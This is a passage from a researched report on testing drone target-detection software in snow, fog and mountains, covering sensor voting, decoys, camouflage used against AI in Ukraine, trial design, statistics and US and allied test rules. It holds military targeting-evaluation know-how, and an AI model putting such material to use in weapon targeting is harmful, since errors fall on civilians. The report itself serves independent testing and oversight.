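The vote mainly improved recall. It found 88 more vehicles than the polarisation camera alone but also made more false reports, about 79 against 56, although Wang and colleagues describe it as suppressing false alarms. Its higher mAP suggests that it would still do better at the same number of false reports, though the paper doesn't show this directly. The gain is a little uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives the polarisation camera an mAP50 of 73.8% instead of 77.2%. That 3.4-point difference is more than half of the 5.5 points by which the vote beat the best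 single camera.

Voting also depends on the boxes overlapping. The vehicles cover only 0.01 to 0.03% of the picture, so an error of a few dozen pixels can keep two boxes for the same vehicle from overlapping. The software enlarges small boxes before comparing them. Without this step, mAP50 fell from 82.7% to 26.0%. The method for moving boxes between cameras treats the scene as a flat plane, so it may work less well on a mountainside, where the distance to the ground varies across the picture.

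### What the plastic vehicles were

The dataset has five classes: metal tank, plastic tank, metal missile vehicle, plastic missile vehicle and jeep. The paper doesn't state what the plastic vehicles were. All the vehicles, including the metal ones, were almost certainly scale models, because the conclusion mentions a gap between "scaled models and real deployments" and leaves real camouflaged targets to future work. The plastic ones also seem to have stood in for decoys, since the paper says polarisation can separate metal targets from "non-metallic decoys".

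The sizes in the pictures fit this reading. The average tank covers about 1,200 pixels in the polarisation images. With that camera's lens, a real tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide would look that small from nearly 700 metres away, and a 1/16-scale model from about 40 metres. The paper gives neither the scale nor the flight height, but if the drone did fly that low, the light passed through far less haze than it would on a real mission.

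Scale models are a poor guide to thermal detection. They have no hot engine, and a small plastic hull warms and cools much faster than many tonnes of steel. In one example, the thermal camera missed a metal model tank. Wang and colleagues attribute this to metal's low emissivity, meaning it gives off little thermal radiation for its temperature. The emissivity they give, 0.05 to 0.3, is typical of bare metal. Most ordinary paints are around 0.9, so a real painted tank may be easier to see than the model was.

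The detector must have told metal from plastic fairly often to reach an mAP of 82.7%. The metal and plastic classes are about equal in number, so a detector that couldn't tell them apart would be wrong about half the time in four of the five classes, and its mAP could hardly exceed 60%. But the paper counts a correctly labelled plastic tank as a successful detection and has no confusion table or scores by class, so readers can't calculate a decoy acceptance rate. A system that accepted a third of the plastic tanks as metal might have a similar overall score to one that accepted a tenth. It is also unclear whether the test pictures came from separate flights, and if they didn't, the detectors could have learned what a few particular models look like.

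### When a vote helps and when it hurts

Voting works well for removing rare, unrelated mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe the three cameras' errors as largely independent. If they are right, we can easily calculate how often an object gets at least two votes. The chances below that each camera marks an object are invented, and the calculation ignores the exception for very confident single boxes.

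| Object | Polarisation | Spectral | Thermal | At least two votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulder | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.7% |
| Decoy that looks right only in visible light | 90% | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Decoy that looks fairly right to all three | 60% | 60% | 60% | 65% |
| Real vehicle in fog | 10% | 10% | 60% | 12% |

The two-out-of-three vote among cameras removes most of the boulders and decoys that fool only one camera. It slightly raises the acceptance rate for a decoy that fools each camera more than half the time, because such a decoy will usually fool at least two of the three. A tester should therefore record the decoy acceptance rate for each camera as well as for the whole system, since adding sensors doesn't always lower it.

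In fog, the vote makes the system miss more vehicles. The polarisation camera uses visible light and the spectral camera uses red and near-infrared light, and fog blocks all of these about equally well. A thermal camera may still detect vehicles through thin fog, but the other two cameras would outvote most of its detections. In the example, a system that would find 60% of vehicles with one camera finds 12% with three. Engineers could switch to the thermal camera alone when visibility is poor, but the false positives from boulders would then return. The paper names cloud and fog as possible problems but doesn't test them.

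Real mistakes are also less independent than those modelled in the table. A dark boulder that has been in the sun all day is warm and sharp-edged, so it could cause false positives in the thermal and polarisation cameras at the same time. The 0.7% is therefore probably too low for a rocky snowfield on a sunny afternoon.

The scenes listed for the dataset are vegetation, grassland, woodland, bare ground, suburbs and towns. None are of snow, where the spectral camera could help less. Near-infrared bands are useful in a forest because living leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly and green paint or fabric often doesn't. Snow is bright throughout the camera's range. That range stops at 0.96 micrometres, just short of the short-wave infrared bands where a white vehicle may stand out.

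*MCOD* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a separate benchmark that also lacks snow, gives some support for using more bands. It tested four camouflage models with either colour or eight-band pictures of objects hidden in parks, gardens, grass and fallen leaves. The extra bands raised the F-measure of all four models, by 0.03 to 0.24. The researchers had removed pictures with poor camouflage, which probably favoured the extra bands, since they can add little when an object is already easy to see in colour. For one model, the extra bands made almost no difference in dim light and slightly lowered the structure score in uneven light, which is very common in mountains.

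### Striped trucks and tyres on wings

Reports from the war in Ukraine show what kinds of camouflage detectors will have to face, but they are weak evidence of how well this camouflage works. In 2026, when Ukraine was using drones to attack supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, photographs appeared of Russian military trucks painted with bold zebra stripes. The broadcaster RFE/RL also describes a later picture of a truck with a swirling black and white pattern. The paint is well documented, but the claim that it was meant to confuse AI comes from outside experts. They are probably right, since the stripes make a truck more obvious to people.

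The effect is much less certain. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's training data would certainly affect its detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint makes vehicles unlike the images the software trained on. Both describe domain shift and are probably right that accuracy would fall, but neither gave a detection rate for painted or unpainted trucks. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology programme, said Ukraine keeps adapting to new Russian camouflage but declined to give specifics.

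Humphreys also said that developers would need to retrain a detector on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern. The TNO results suggest that thousands of real photographs may not be necessary, since training on artificial images recovered much of the performance lost to foliage and nets without any real camouflaged examples. But TNO didn't test stripes, and its detector worked from close-up images of the vehicles. Humphreys's point that a pattern may soon change matters more for testing, because a detector's score on patterns from its training set gives little idea of how it will handle a new one. The tester should therefore keep at least one pattern out of training.

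A detector that ignores paint could also cause more harm to civilians. De Cubber noted that developers who train a detector on military buses wouldn't want it to mark school buses too. Colour and markings may help distinguish an army truck from a civilian one of the same make, and both use the roads where these drones look for targets. If developers retrain a detector to find trucks of any colour, they need to test it again on civilian trucks. Otherwise, false positives could rise unnoticed as recall on striped vehicles improves.

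The effect of the stripes also depends on the operator's role. Humphreys thinks that a person can easily see through the disguise, and Brave1's spokesman said that a human always authorises a strike. If operators watch the whole video, the stripes might even help them notice the truck. If they see only what the software has flagged, a truck that the detector misses stays hidden from them, however bright its paint. A trial therefore needs to present images to operators the same way they receive them in use.

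Pictures from 2023 show an older example, tyres laid on the wings of valuable Russian aircraft. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with the tyres on, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising a plane, according to RFE/RL. Her job makes this better evidence than an outsider's opinion, but she gave no figures and didn't name the models. The tyres cover part of the wings but leave the outline mostly visible, so this case is closer to the TNO foliage test than to the striped trucks.

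Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases as very simple decoys, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete. A flat outline can have the right length and shape from directly above, but it has no height, so it casts no shadow and looks wrong from the side. A test that used only pictures taken from directly above, under cloud, would probably overestimate how often a detector mistakes such an outline for the real thing in other conditions.

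Both sides in Ukraine have also used inflatable and wooden copies of weapons. When a missile or drone hits one, the attacker has wasted a weapon, but this is weak evidence about how image detectors perform. A person may have chosen the target from a photograph, or suspected a decoy and fired anyway because leaving a real launcher intact would be worse. To measure how often a detector mistakes decoys for real weapons, a tester would also need to know how many decoys it rejected, which battlefield reports don't usually record. Successful decoys are more likely to make the news, so counting reported hits would exaggerate the rate.

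Snow could change how convincing decoys are. A heavy vehicle leaves deeper tracks than a light decoy, but fresh snowfall hides this difference. Thick snow may also cover the details that distinguish a decoy from a real vehicle. A decoy acceptance rate measured on bare ground in summer might therefore be too high or too low for winter, and only a winter test would show which.

### US Army camouflage trials

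US Army researchers have also tested camouflage in the Arctic that could adapt to changing landscapes (Seck, 2026, *In Arctic, US Army researchers test camo that could adapt*). They took the idea from Arctic foxes, which are white in winter and brown in summer. The trial isn't evidence that the material makes objects harder for detectors to find.

A warm person or vehicle can still stand out in a thermal image even when its camouflage matches the colour of snow. According to the Department of War's *Snipers Test Signature Management Tech to Enhance Health, Safety*, instructors on the US Army Sniper Course at Fort Benning, Georgia, have evaluated covers that look like camouflage nets and are designed to defeat thermal sensors on the ground and in the air. They became interested after a drone exercise in early 2025. This describes what the covers are meant to do, and a result from Georgia might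 not hold in the Arctic, where the difference between body heat and the background is much larger.

These covers are for people, but neither the TNO nor the Fuzhou study tested detectors on camouflaged people. A person seen from a drone is far smaller than a truck, so a good score on netted vehicles doesn't show that a detector can find covered soldiers.

The thaw may be the hardest season for covers that change colour, because the ground is part white and part brown, and a cover of one colour will not match all of it. Melt patches are also most likely to cause false alarms then. If a detector finds more covered soldiers during the thaw than in midwinter, the tester should check the false alarm rate on the same flights, because a detector that marks every dark patch in a snowfield would also find more covered soldiers.

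## Planning and running a field trial

A field trial tests a detector in real weather, on objects whose positions the tester knows, with the aircraft and cameras that the unit will use. Trials are slow and expensive, and testers can't recreate the same fog. They usually can't repeat the flights if they discover afterwards that every truck stood beside a road, or that the developers changed the model on the third day. Much of the work therefore comes before the first flight.

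### Fixing the model and the rules

The tester first saves a copy of the exact model under test and records everything else that affects its output, such as the confidence threshold, tile size, camera settings and any rule that a detection must persist for several frames. Armies can now retrain models very quickly, so this step is easy to neglect. In ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*, the commander of the US 4th Infantry Division describes spending the previous week training models to recognise tanks. If developers retrain a model halfway through a trial, the flights test two different detectors and provide only half the evidence for each.

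The tester should set the detection threshold before the trial, using earlier pictures of empty ground in the same area. A tester who tries 20 thresholds on the trial data and keeps the best will report a result that is partly luck. The software can still save every box above a very low confidence score so the tester can plot recall against false alarms later, but the model should pass or fail at the threshold chosen beforehand.

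Before anyone knows the results, the tester also writes down the pass mark, which official requirements may supply, and the rules for hard cases, such as whether a burnt-out tank counts as a target. Otherwise, people might be tempted to decide afterward that a missed truck was too deeply buried to count.

### Nine runs instead of 36

No trial can cover every combination of operating conditions. Suppose the tester varies only the four conditions that seem to matter most, with three states of the ground, three visibility bands, two times of day and two sensors. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) works through an example of the same size and removes two of the 36 because they break the example's rules. A tester can likewise drop combinations that never occur, such as midday fog in a valley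 where fog always clears by 10 a.m.

Nine runs are enough to include every pair of levels at least once:

| Run | Ground | Visibility | Time | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bare | Over 5 km | Midday | Colour |
| 2 | Bare | 1–5 km | Dawn | Thermal |
| 3 | Bare | Under 1 km | Midday | Thermal |
| 4 | Fresh snow | Over 5 km | Dawn | Colour |
| 5 | Fresh snow | 1–5 km | Midday | Colour |
| 6 | Fresh snow | Under 1 km | Midday | Thermal |
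| 7 | Thaw | Over 5 km | Dawn | Thermal |
| 8 | Thaw | 1–5 km | Midday | Thermal |
| 9 | Thaw | Under 1 km | Dawn | Colour |

Fresh snow, for example, appears with each visibility band, time of day and camera. Covering every pair takes at least nine runs, because the ground states and visibility bands alone make nine combinations. Engineers call such a plan a pairwise covering array.

The method comes from ordinary software testing. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page from the US standards institute NIST, reports that one or two factors caused most of the software failures studied, and that nearly all involved no more than six. It recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors, because testing pairs is not enough. With only four factors, that means flying all 36 combinations.

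The nine runs include fresh snow at dawn, the thermal camera at dawn, and the thermal camera over fresh snow, but never all three together. A truck parked overnight under new snow has no engine heat and may have almost no thermal contrast at dawn. A detector could pass all nine runs and still miss every such truck. The plan covers 35 of the 60 possible combinations of three levels. The plan also makes failures hard to explain, since a low score in run 9 could come from the thaw, the fog, the hour or the camera.

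Accidents often involve several conditions at once. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a camera that failed to recognise a white truck, which is a problem mainly when the background is also bright.

### How well pairwise plans work for trained models

The best recent evidence on this question comes from models that answer questions about pictures. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) altered the pictures in 20 ways (for instance, blur and noise, each at four strengths) and the wording of the questions in another 20, then tested each question under all 400 combinations. Of the questions that two of the models answered correctly under every change applied alone, 26 to 29% were answered wrongly under at least one combination. Yet fewer than 0.6% of the answers to those questions under combined changes were wrong, so an average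 score would have hidden the problem.

Wan and Wang also compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations. For the same two models, pairwise covering arrays found 53 to 57% of the vulnerable questions, starting with the strongest changes found 65 to 68%, and an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. These were artificial edits to everyday pictures, so the percentages won't carry over to drones in fog. But the comparison suggests that a tester with a few spare flights should use them on the combinations that look hardest, such as a cold truck under fresh snow at dawn. This approach would still miss some failures, because 11 to 14% of the questions that passed all 25 of the strongest combinations failed under a milder one.

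A covering array is also a poor basis for an average. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) tried sets covering combinations of two, three and four features on an object detector, and concludes that such sets never reproduce the developer's quality figures. One likely reason is that an array gives rare and common combinations similar weight. Suppose recall is 90% in the six runs with visibility above 1 km and 30% in the three below it. The average over the nine runs is 70%. But if visibility falls below 1 km on only a tenth of days, a unit could expect average recall of 84% over a season. The tester should report each run separately and weight any average by how often each run's conditions occur.

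Combinations can also help predict where a detector will fail before the trial flights begin. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring the difference between two datasets by the combinations of conditions each contains. The nine-run table has 37 pairs of levels. If the training images include only 20 of them, the other 17 are obvious places to look for failures. *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) describes an aircraft detector that was trained on about 22,000 images from Southern California and did significantly worse in Northern California. The measure might help in cases like this. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) showed that coverage of combinations can identify harder test sets, but it tested this on handwritten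 digits, which is weak evidence for drone images. The measure also misses any condition that nobody thought to list, such as tanks with their turrets blown off.

In the mountains, a pairwise plan may save less than it seems to. With both cameras on one aircraft, a crew can test two combinations per flight, or four a day by flying at dawn and midday. The nine runs already require nine different mixes of ground and visibility, so if visibility stays in the same band until midday, the crew can test all 36 combinations in the same nine days. Fog often clears sooner, so some combinations would need extra days, but waiting for the weather probably costs more than the additional flights.

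### Placing vehicles, decoys and civilian objects

The team surveys the position of every object, ideally to within half a metre. An ordinary phone's position reading can be off by several metres, so a detection box on the next boulder might be counted as correct.

Choosing the sites at random helps expose detectors that rely on shortcuts. If drivers park wherever it is easy, most trucks will stand at the end of fresh tracks, and a detector that relies on tracks will look better than it is. The tester can list all the suitable sites, draw from the list at random, and put some vehicles out before the snow falls so that it covers their tracks. Driving a truck to a few sites and away again also helps, because a detector that marks those sites is reacting to the tracks.

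Decoys and civilian vehicles should occupy the same kinds of site as the targets. *Wide angle SAR data for target discrimination research* describes a 2008 US Air Force radar collection that had repeated makes and models of vehicle in three car parks, some near the centre of the scene and some far from it. Seven "confuser" vehicles were present on some of the radar's orbits. Repeating a model helps separate the effect of the place from that of the vehicle. If a trial had only one tank, in the shade, and one truck, in the sun, nobody could tell whether the shade or the type of vehicle had caused a miss. Swapping objects between sites on different days has the same benefit, and it produces matched pictures of each site with and without a target.

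### Flying and recording

Some flights should cover ground without any targets, and someone has to check on foot or in close-up pictures that the ground is empty. These flights take time. Flying at 250 metres, the Swedish drone described earlier photographs a strip about 430 metres wide. At 13 metres a second, it would need five hours to cover 100 square kilometres, even without turns or overlap.

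The crew can't choose the weather, so each morning it picks the run that fits the conditions. Instruments near the targets log visibility every minute, and the tester uses these readings to assign each pass to a visibility band. If fog cuts visibility to 600 metres during a pass planned for 1 to 5 km, the tester moves the pass to the lower band or flies it again, according to a rule set in advance.

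Automatic logging is worth the effort because cold makes even note-taking difficult. Henderson (2023) reports in *Data collection at Cold Regions Test Center involves layers of clothing* that a US Army data collector who has worked in desert, tropical and arctic trials considers the arctic the hardest.

### Scoring without seeing the boxes

The people who mark the true objects in the images should work from the survey and the raw pictures, without seeing the detector's output. A box around a vague grey patch can easily persuade someone that the patch is a truck. Software can then match their boxes to the detector's. If people must settle a doubtful case, they shouldn't know which model produced the box.

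If analysts search the same pictures without the detector's help, their results can provide the human baseline that the Maven team lacked. Each analyst should see only a limited number of pictures. MilitarySpot's *Army Soldiers Test New Sensor Capabilities* reports that Army researchers cap the number of images in their sensor tests because tired soldiers would bias the results downwards.

At a US Army counter-drone event in May 2026, the companies detecting drones did not score their own results. Seventeen companies submitted their findings to an Army research centre, which compared them with the drones' actual flight paths. The centre's project manager, quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army-industry collaboration advances counter-UAS technology*, called the centre an "honest broker". The companies also collected data throughout to improve their own systems, which is sensible in a development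 exercise, but those recordings could no longer serve as an independent test of the improved versions.

Keeping trial images from developers deprives them of local images, which were the most effective remedy in the studies that tried them. One compromise is to divide the images by valley and day before anyone looks at the results. The developers get one part for retraining, and the tester withholds the other. The withheld part becomes a less reliable test with repeated use. If developers submit ten versions and keep whichever scores best, they have begun to fit the model to the test, even though they haven't seen the images.

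### How many passes, and how much ground

Suppose the detector finds the target in 27 of 30 independent passes. The observed recall is 90%, but the 95% interval for the true recall runs from about 73% to 98%. If the true recall were at the lower limit, the detector would find the target 27 or more times in only 2.5% of such trials, and at the upper limit it would find it 27 or fewer times equally rarely. A planner who needs 85% recall can't conclude from this trial that the detector has it.

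With ten times as many passes and the same recall (270 out of 300), the interval would narrow to about 86% to 93%. Spreading 30 passes over the nine runs would widen the interval for each run, because each would get only three or four passes. Three detections in three passes are compatible with a true recall as low as 29%. A small trial can therefore measure recall fairly well in one condition or check nine conditions for severe failures, but it can't measure recall well in all nine.

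False alarms need a different calculation because the tester counts them over an area. If they occur independently at a true rate of F per square kilometre, the chance of seeing none in A square kilometres is exp(−FA). When A is 100, this chance is 5% if F is 0.03, so a search of 100 square kilometres without a false alarm gives an upper limit of about 0.03 per square kilometre, with 95% confidence. Over the 140,000 square kilometres in the Global Hawk example, that limit would still allow 4,200 false alarms a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01 per square kilometre, the tester would have to search 300 square kilometres without a false alarm.

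The limit applies only to ground similar to that covered in the trial. Ten flights over the same ten square kilometres don't count as 100 square kilometres of coverage, because a boulder that the detector ignored on the first pass will probably not trigger it on the second. False alarms also cluster, which makes the rate less certain. Five in 100 square kilometres would normally give a confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.12 per square kilometre, but if all five came from one boulder field, the rate in the next valley could easily fall outside that interval.

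### Why 9,000 frames are not 9,000 tests

Thirty passes of ten seconds each, at 30 frames a second, produce 9,000 frames. If the detector marks the target in 90% of them and the tester treats every frame as a separate test, the 95% confidence interval shrinks to between 89.4% and 90.6%. This is far too narrow, because consecutive frames are so similar. Snow that covers a truck's turret in one frame still covers it a thirtieth of a second later, so the second frame adds very little information.

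Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of frames, m is the number in each pass, and ρ is the correlation between results within a pass, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ρ at 1, the 9,000 frames count as 30 effective tests. With ρ at 0.5, they count as about 60. Collecting frames faster hardly helps, because 60 frames a second would give 18,000 frames but still only about 60 effective tests at ρ = 0.5.

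Passes can be correlated too. Thirty passes over one truck on one afternoon share the truck, the snow on it and the light, so they may provide only as much information as a few independent passes. Using different vehicles, sites and days makes passes more independent. Using different days probably matters most in the mountains, because the weather affects every vehicle at once.

The tester can allow for shared conditions by resampling whole days. Software draws days at random from the trial, some more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the recall. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results give a more realistic interval. Wan and Wang similarly resample whole pictures, because several of their questions can be about the same picture. With only nine days the interval would be rough, but still much better than one based on frames.

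### Recorded images and simulation

Recorded images are easy to reuse, and two models can be tested on the same ones, so the weather can't explain a difference in their scores. However, the choice of recordings determines which conditions are tested. For example, researchers report results on MSTAR, the US radar collection discussed earlier, under "standard" and "extended" operating conditions.

In the standard test, the radar usually looks down at 17 degrees in the training images and 15 degrees in the test images. A vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a radar shadow 8.2 metres long at the first angle and 9.3 metres at the second, so the images are very similar. The extended tests include steeper angles (at 30 degrees the shadow shrinks to 4.3 metres), turned turrets, different versions of a vehicle, and partly hidden vehicles. The programme's extended conditions do not include snow or fog. But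 reporting standard and extended scores separately suits a field trial well, because a buyer can see how much of a good result comes from conditions that resemble the training images.

Simulation can cover weather that did not occur during the trial. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, a 2019 paper on testing driving software in simulated scenes, uses covering arrays for factors with a few fixed levels and searches continuous factors for failures. It notes that testers usually add random sampling to catch faults that the array misses.

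The tester could also use a simulator to choose which real flights to make, by running all 36 combinations in simulation and flying those with the most failures first. The learned order that found about 80% of the vulnerable questions used the same principle. However, that order came from other models given the same kinds of edits, and going from simulated snow to real snow is a larger step than going from one model to another.

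The trial can show whether the simulator is reliable. The crew photographs the same vehicles in clear air and in fog, and the tester adds simulated fog to the clear pictures, matching the visibility measured in the real fog. If the detector finds 60% of the vehicles in the simulated fog but 35% in the real fog, the simulation is too easy and shouldn't replace missing flights. Even an accurate image simulator leaves out ice on the lens, weak radio links and flights cut short by wind.

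### A cold test site in Alaska

According to *Arctic Regions Test Center automotive test track tests* (Schauer, 2025), the US Defense Department's only test centre for extreme cold is at Fort Greely, Alaska. It was known for decades as the Cold Regions Test Center and had become the Arctic Regions Test Center by May 2024 (Schauer, 2024, *New commander takes reins at U.S. Army Arctic Regions Test Center*).

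Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson's *Cold Regions Test Center* (2012), an official fact sheet, lists much of what a detector trial would need: about 2,700 square kilometres of range, an airfield for drones, weather stations, and mountains of up to 4,000 metres within 30 km. It snows there on 51 days in an average winter, compared with 37 in Changjin, North Korea, and 21 in Ghazni, Afghanistan. The short winter days leave long periods of darkness for testing night sensors.

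Alaska doesn't have every kind of snow all year, however. The average daily low in winter is −19 °C at the test centre but about −1 °C at the Bosnian location on the same sheet. A midwinter trial in Alaska would therefore include few melt patches, so an army preparing for Bosnia would learn more by flying in the Alaskan spring.

According to the fact sheet, testers often book large blocks of range time because cold-weather tests depend entirely on the weather. Even a large block may not be enough. When spring came early in 2025, the Army had to move a test of arctic clothing from Alaska to a cold chamber in Arizona (Schauer, 2025, *All-Range Tactical Clothing system tested at Yuma Test Center*). A drone trial has no such fallback, because a chamber is too small to contain a valley.

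More drones are now flying in Alaska. The U.S. Army's *11th Airborne Division Prepares to Test Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) announced large-scale tests near Fort Wainwright for February 2026. It covers building drones and training operators, so it doesn't show how well any detector works in snow.

### The Army's aided target recognition tests

The Army is also developing "aided target recognition", its term for software that finds possible targets for a soldier to check. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025), the Army's own account, describes how a small drone at Fort Irwin, in the Californian desert, launched, flew to an area, searched it and sent back the targets it detected without further human control. A squad leader called the system a "game changer". The program's lead said the system had not yet been fielded.

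The account includes no recall, false alarm rate or number of targets. The squad leader's opinion is useful evidence that soldiers may want such a tool, but weak evidence that it is accurate, because soldiers can't easily notice the targets it misses.

ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that the Army has since tried the software with an operational unit and plans a live flight at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The Army trains the models on targets in a range of environments to help them find hidden or camouflaged ones in degraded conditions. The report gives no performance figures and doesn't name the environments, so readers can't tell whether the training images include snow.

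Yuma is a desert site. A flight there can test whether the software works on the aircraft and how often desert rocks and bushes cause false detections, but a good result would be very weak evidence of its performance over snow. The Army could follow the flight with a winter trial fairly easily, since the Alaskan test centre is part of the same command as the range at Yuma.

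## Official test rules and the decision to field a system

A field trial produces a recall and a false alarm rate for each condition, and someone then has to decide where the unit may use the detector. The main US rules specify who takes part in that decision and what kinds of evidence they need, but set no limits on missed targets or false alarms.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies only to weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't normally cover a detector that marks vehicles in images from an unarmed drone. If engineers put the same detector on an armed drone to point out targets to the operator, the drone counts as a semi-autonomous weapon system and the directive applies. A drone that can select and attack targets without further human intervention counts as autonomous.

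Both kinds of system need testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that they will work in "realistic operational environments" against an enemy who adapts. The directive also lists decoys among the causes of failure, but it doesn't specify terrain. A tester could reasonably read it as requiring decoys in the test area, and snow tests if the unit will fight in snow, while a program office could call a desert range realistic. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the text used to require testing to "ensure" that systems would work under these conditions, and calls the new wording softer. The new wording is also more accurate, since 27 detections in 30 passes can't ensure that a system will work. But the directive doesn't state a confidence level, so nobody can tell how much confidence is sufficient.

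Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls into one of a few exempt categories, such as supervised systems that defend a base. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Moving it from desert to snowy mountains could well require one, although the directive doesn't define how large the change must be. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, but the service that owns them must still watch for changes that call for more testing. In an urgent case the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but that waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing.

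The 2023 text may soon be replaced. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and yearly reviews after that. No new version seems to be public yet, so testers should check for one before relying on the 2023 text. The memorandum also ordered standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days, but agencies may classify them. It defines robustness as maintaining performance under varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". To meet that definition, a detector trained in the desert would have to perform reasonably well in snow.

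### The US manual on testing AI

Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers more detectors because it also applies to systems that aren't weapons. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as most box-drawing detectors do. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, so it probably wouldn't cover CFCamo, the camouflage model that answers in text and learned partly from rewards.

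The manual requires an independent test set that developers never see. This set must represent operational conditions and include examples unlike the training data, which is close to what a tester needs for snow. But the images may be real, artificial or both, so simulated snow could satisfy the wording. The set must also have "no common instance" with the training data. Unless a team treats a whole flight as one instance, it could follow this rule literally and still have leakage by putting neighbouring video frames, which are different images, in separate sets.

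The manual requires test strategies to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but not a false alarm rate per square kilometre or a separate score for scenes without targets. It defines "negative testing" as feeding software invalid or unexpected inputs, so a buyer who reads that a detector has passed negative testing can't assume that anyone tested it on scenes without targets.

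The manual's rules on change are more useful. Each program must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding, and must monitor for changes in design or environment. Test plans must state when and how often developers retrain the model, including during the trial itself. The manual also notes that training twice on the same data can produce two different models, which is a good reason to test every retrained version.

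| Question | Directive 3000.09 | Manual 5000.101 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in the terrain of use? | Realistic environments; no terrain named | Representative data; no terrain named |
| False alarm limit? | None | None |
| Scenes without targets? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Retest after retraining? | Yes, to an "appropriate" extent | Yes, when the program's own triggers are met |

### Guidance, tools and other countries' rules

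According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, instructions and manuals state what testers must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives guidance on testing during development. The Department of Defense (2025) followed it in September with a guidebook on autonomous systems.

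The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, has published test frameworks and runs JATIC, a programme that supplies shared software for testing vision models. Some of these tools alter images to imitate changes in weather or sensor, and others compare datasets. The tools make a snow test cheaper to prepare, but they don't require anyone to run one. CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) acknowledges that testing every operating condition is impossible and concludes that testing must continue after fielding. CNAS (2025) adds that technical scores may not correlate directly with operational performance. For example, a detector could gain five points of recall without helping analysts find more trucks if they have no time to check its alarms.

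The best-known outside study of the problem, the US National Academies' 2023 review of AI testing for the Air Force, found that the service lacked a standard, repeatable process and recommended putting a senior official in charge. The manual and guidebooks have since supplied part of that process for all the services, but they don't show that the Air Force followed the study's other recommendations.

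The UK's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers all defence AI, from office software to weapons. It calls for teams to manage risk and keep evidence of performance throughout a system's life, so a retrained detector should need new evidence. Because JSP 936 is a general directive, each project decides its own test sites, test scenes without targets, and false alarm limits.

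NATO's 2021 principles call for testing within well-defined uses across the whole life cycle, and its 2024 strategy aims for shared testing across the alliance. Neither sets limits for detectors. In October 2024, India launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in its armed forces. The framework's five principles include reliability and robustness, but its public announcement gives no false alarm limit or rule for mountain terrain. An Indian unit in the Himalayas would probably need to write those requirements itself, as would a British or American unit.

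### Fewer independent testers and faster fielding

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, independently checks whether major weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within a week. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which covers a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, reports that the number had risen to 45 by September 2025. The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025.

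The staff cuts don't explain all of that drop, because some programs had finished testing, merged or ended. GAO found a risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case of one reaching troops. The remaining staff told GAO they now cover more programs, often outside their own fields. They warned that the services could use rapid acquisition routes to avoid legally required tests. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 active programs on one such route.

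The public may also see less of the office's work. Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة.. مخاوف من إخفاء العيوب؟*, relaying an article in Responsible Statecraft, reports that the Pentagon took 25 years of the office's annual reports off public view and proposed cutting its 2027 budget by two thirds. The Pentagon's reason was that enemies could use AI to assemble the reports into a map of American weaknesses. That is a real concern, but the reports were also one of the few places where outsiders could learn that a system had failed its tests. (Lebanon24 gives a fall from 251 programs to 152, so the exact counts are uncertain.)

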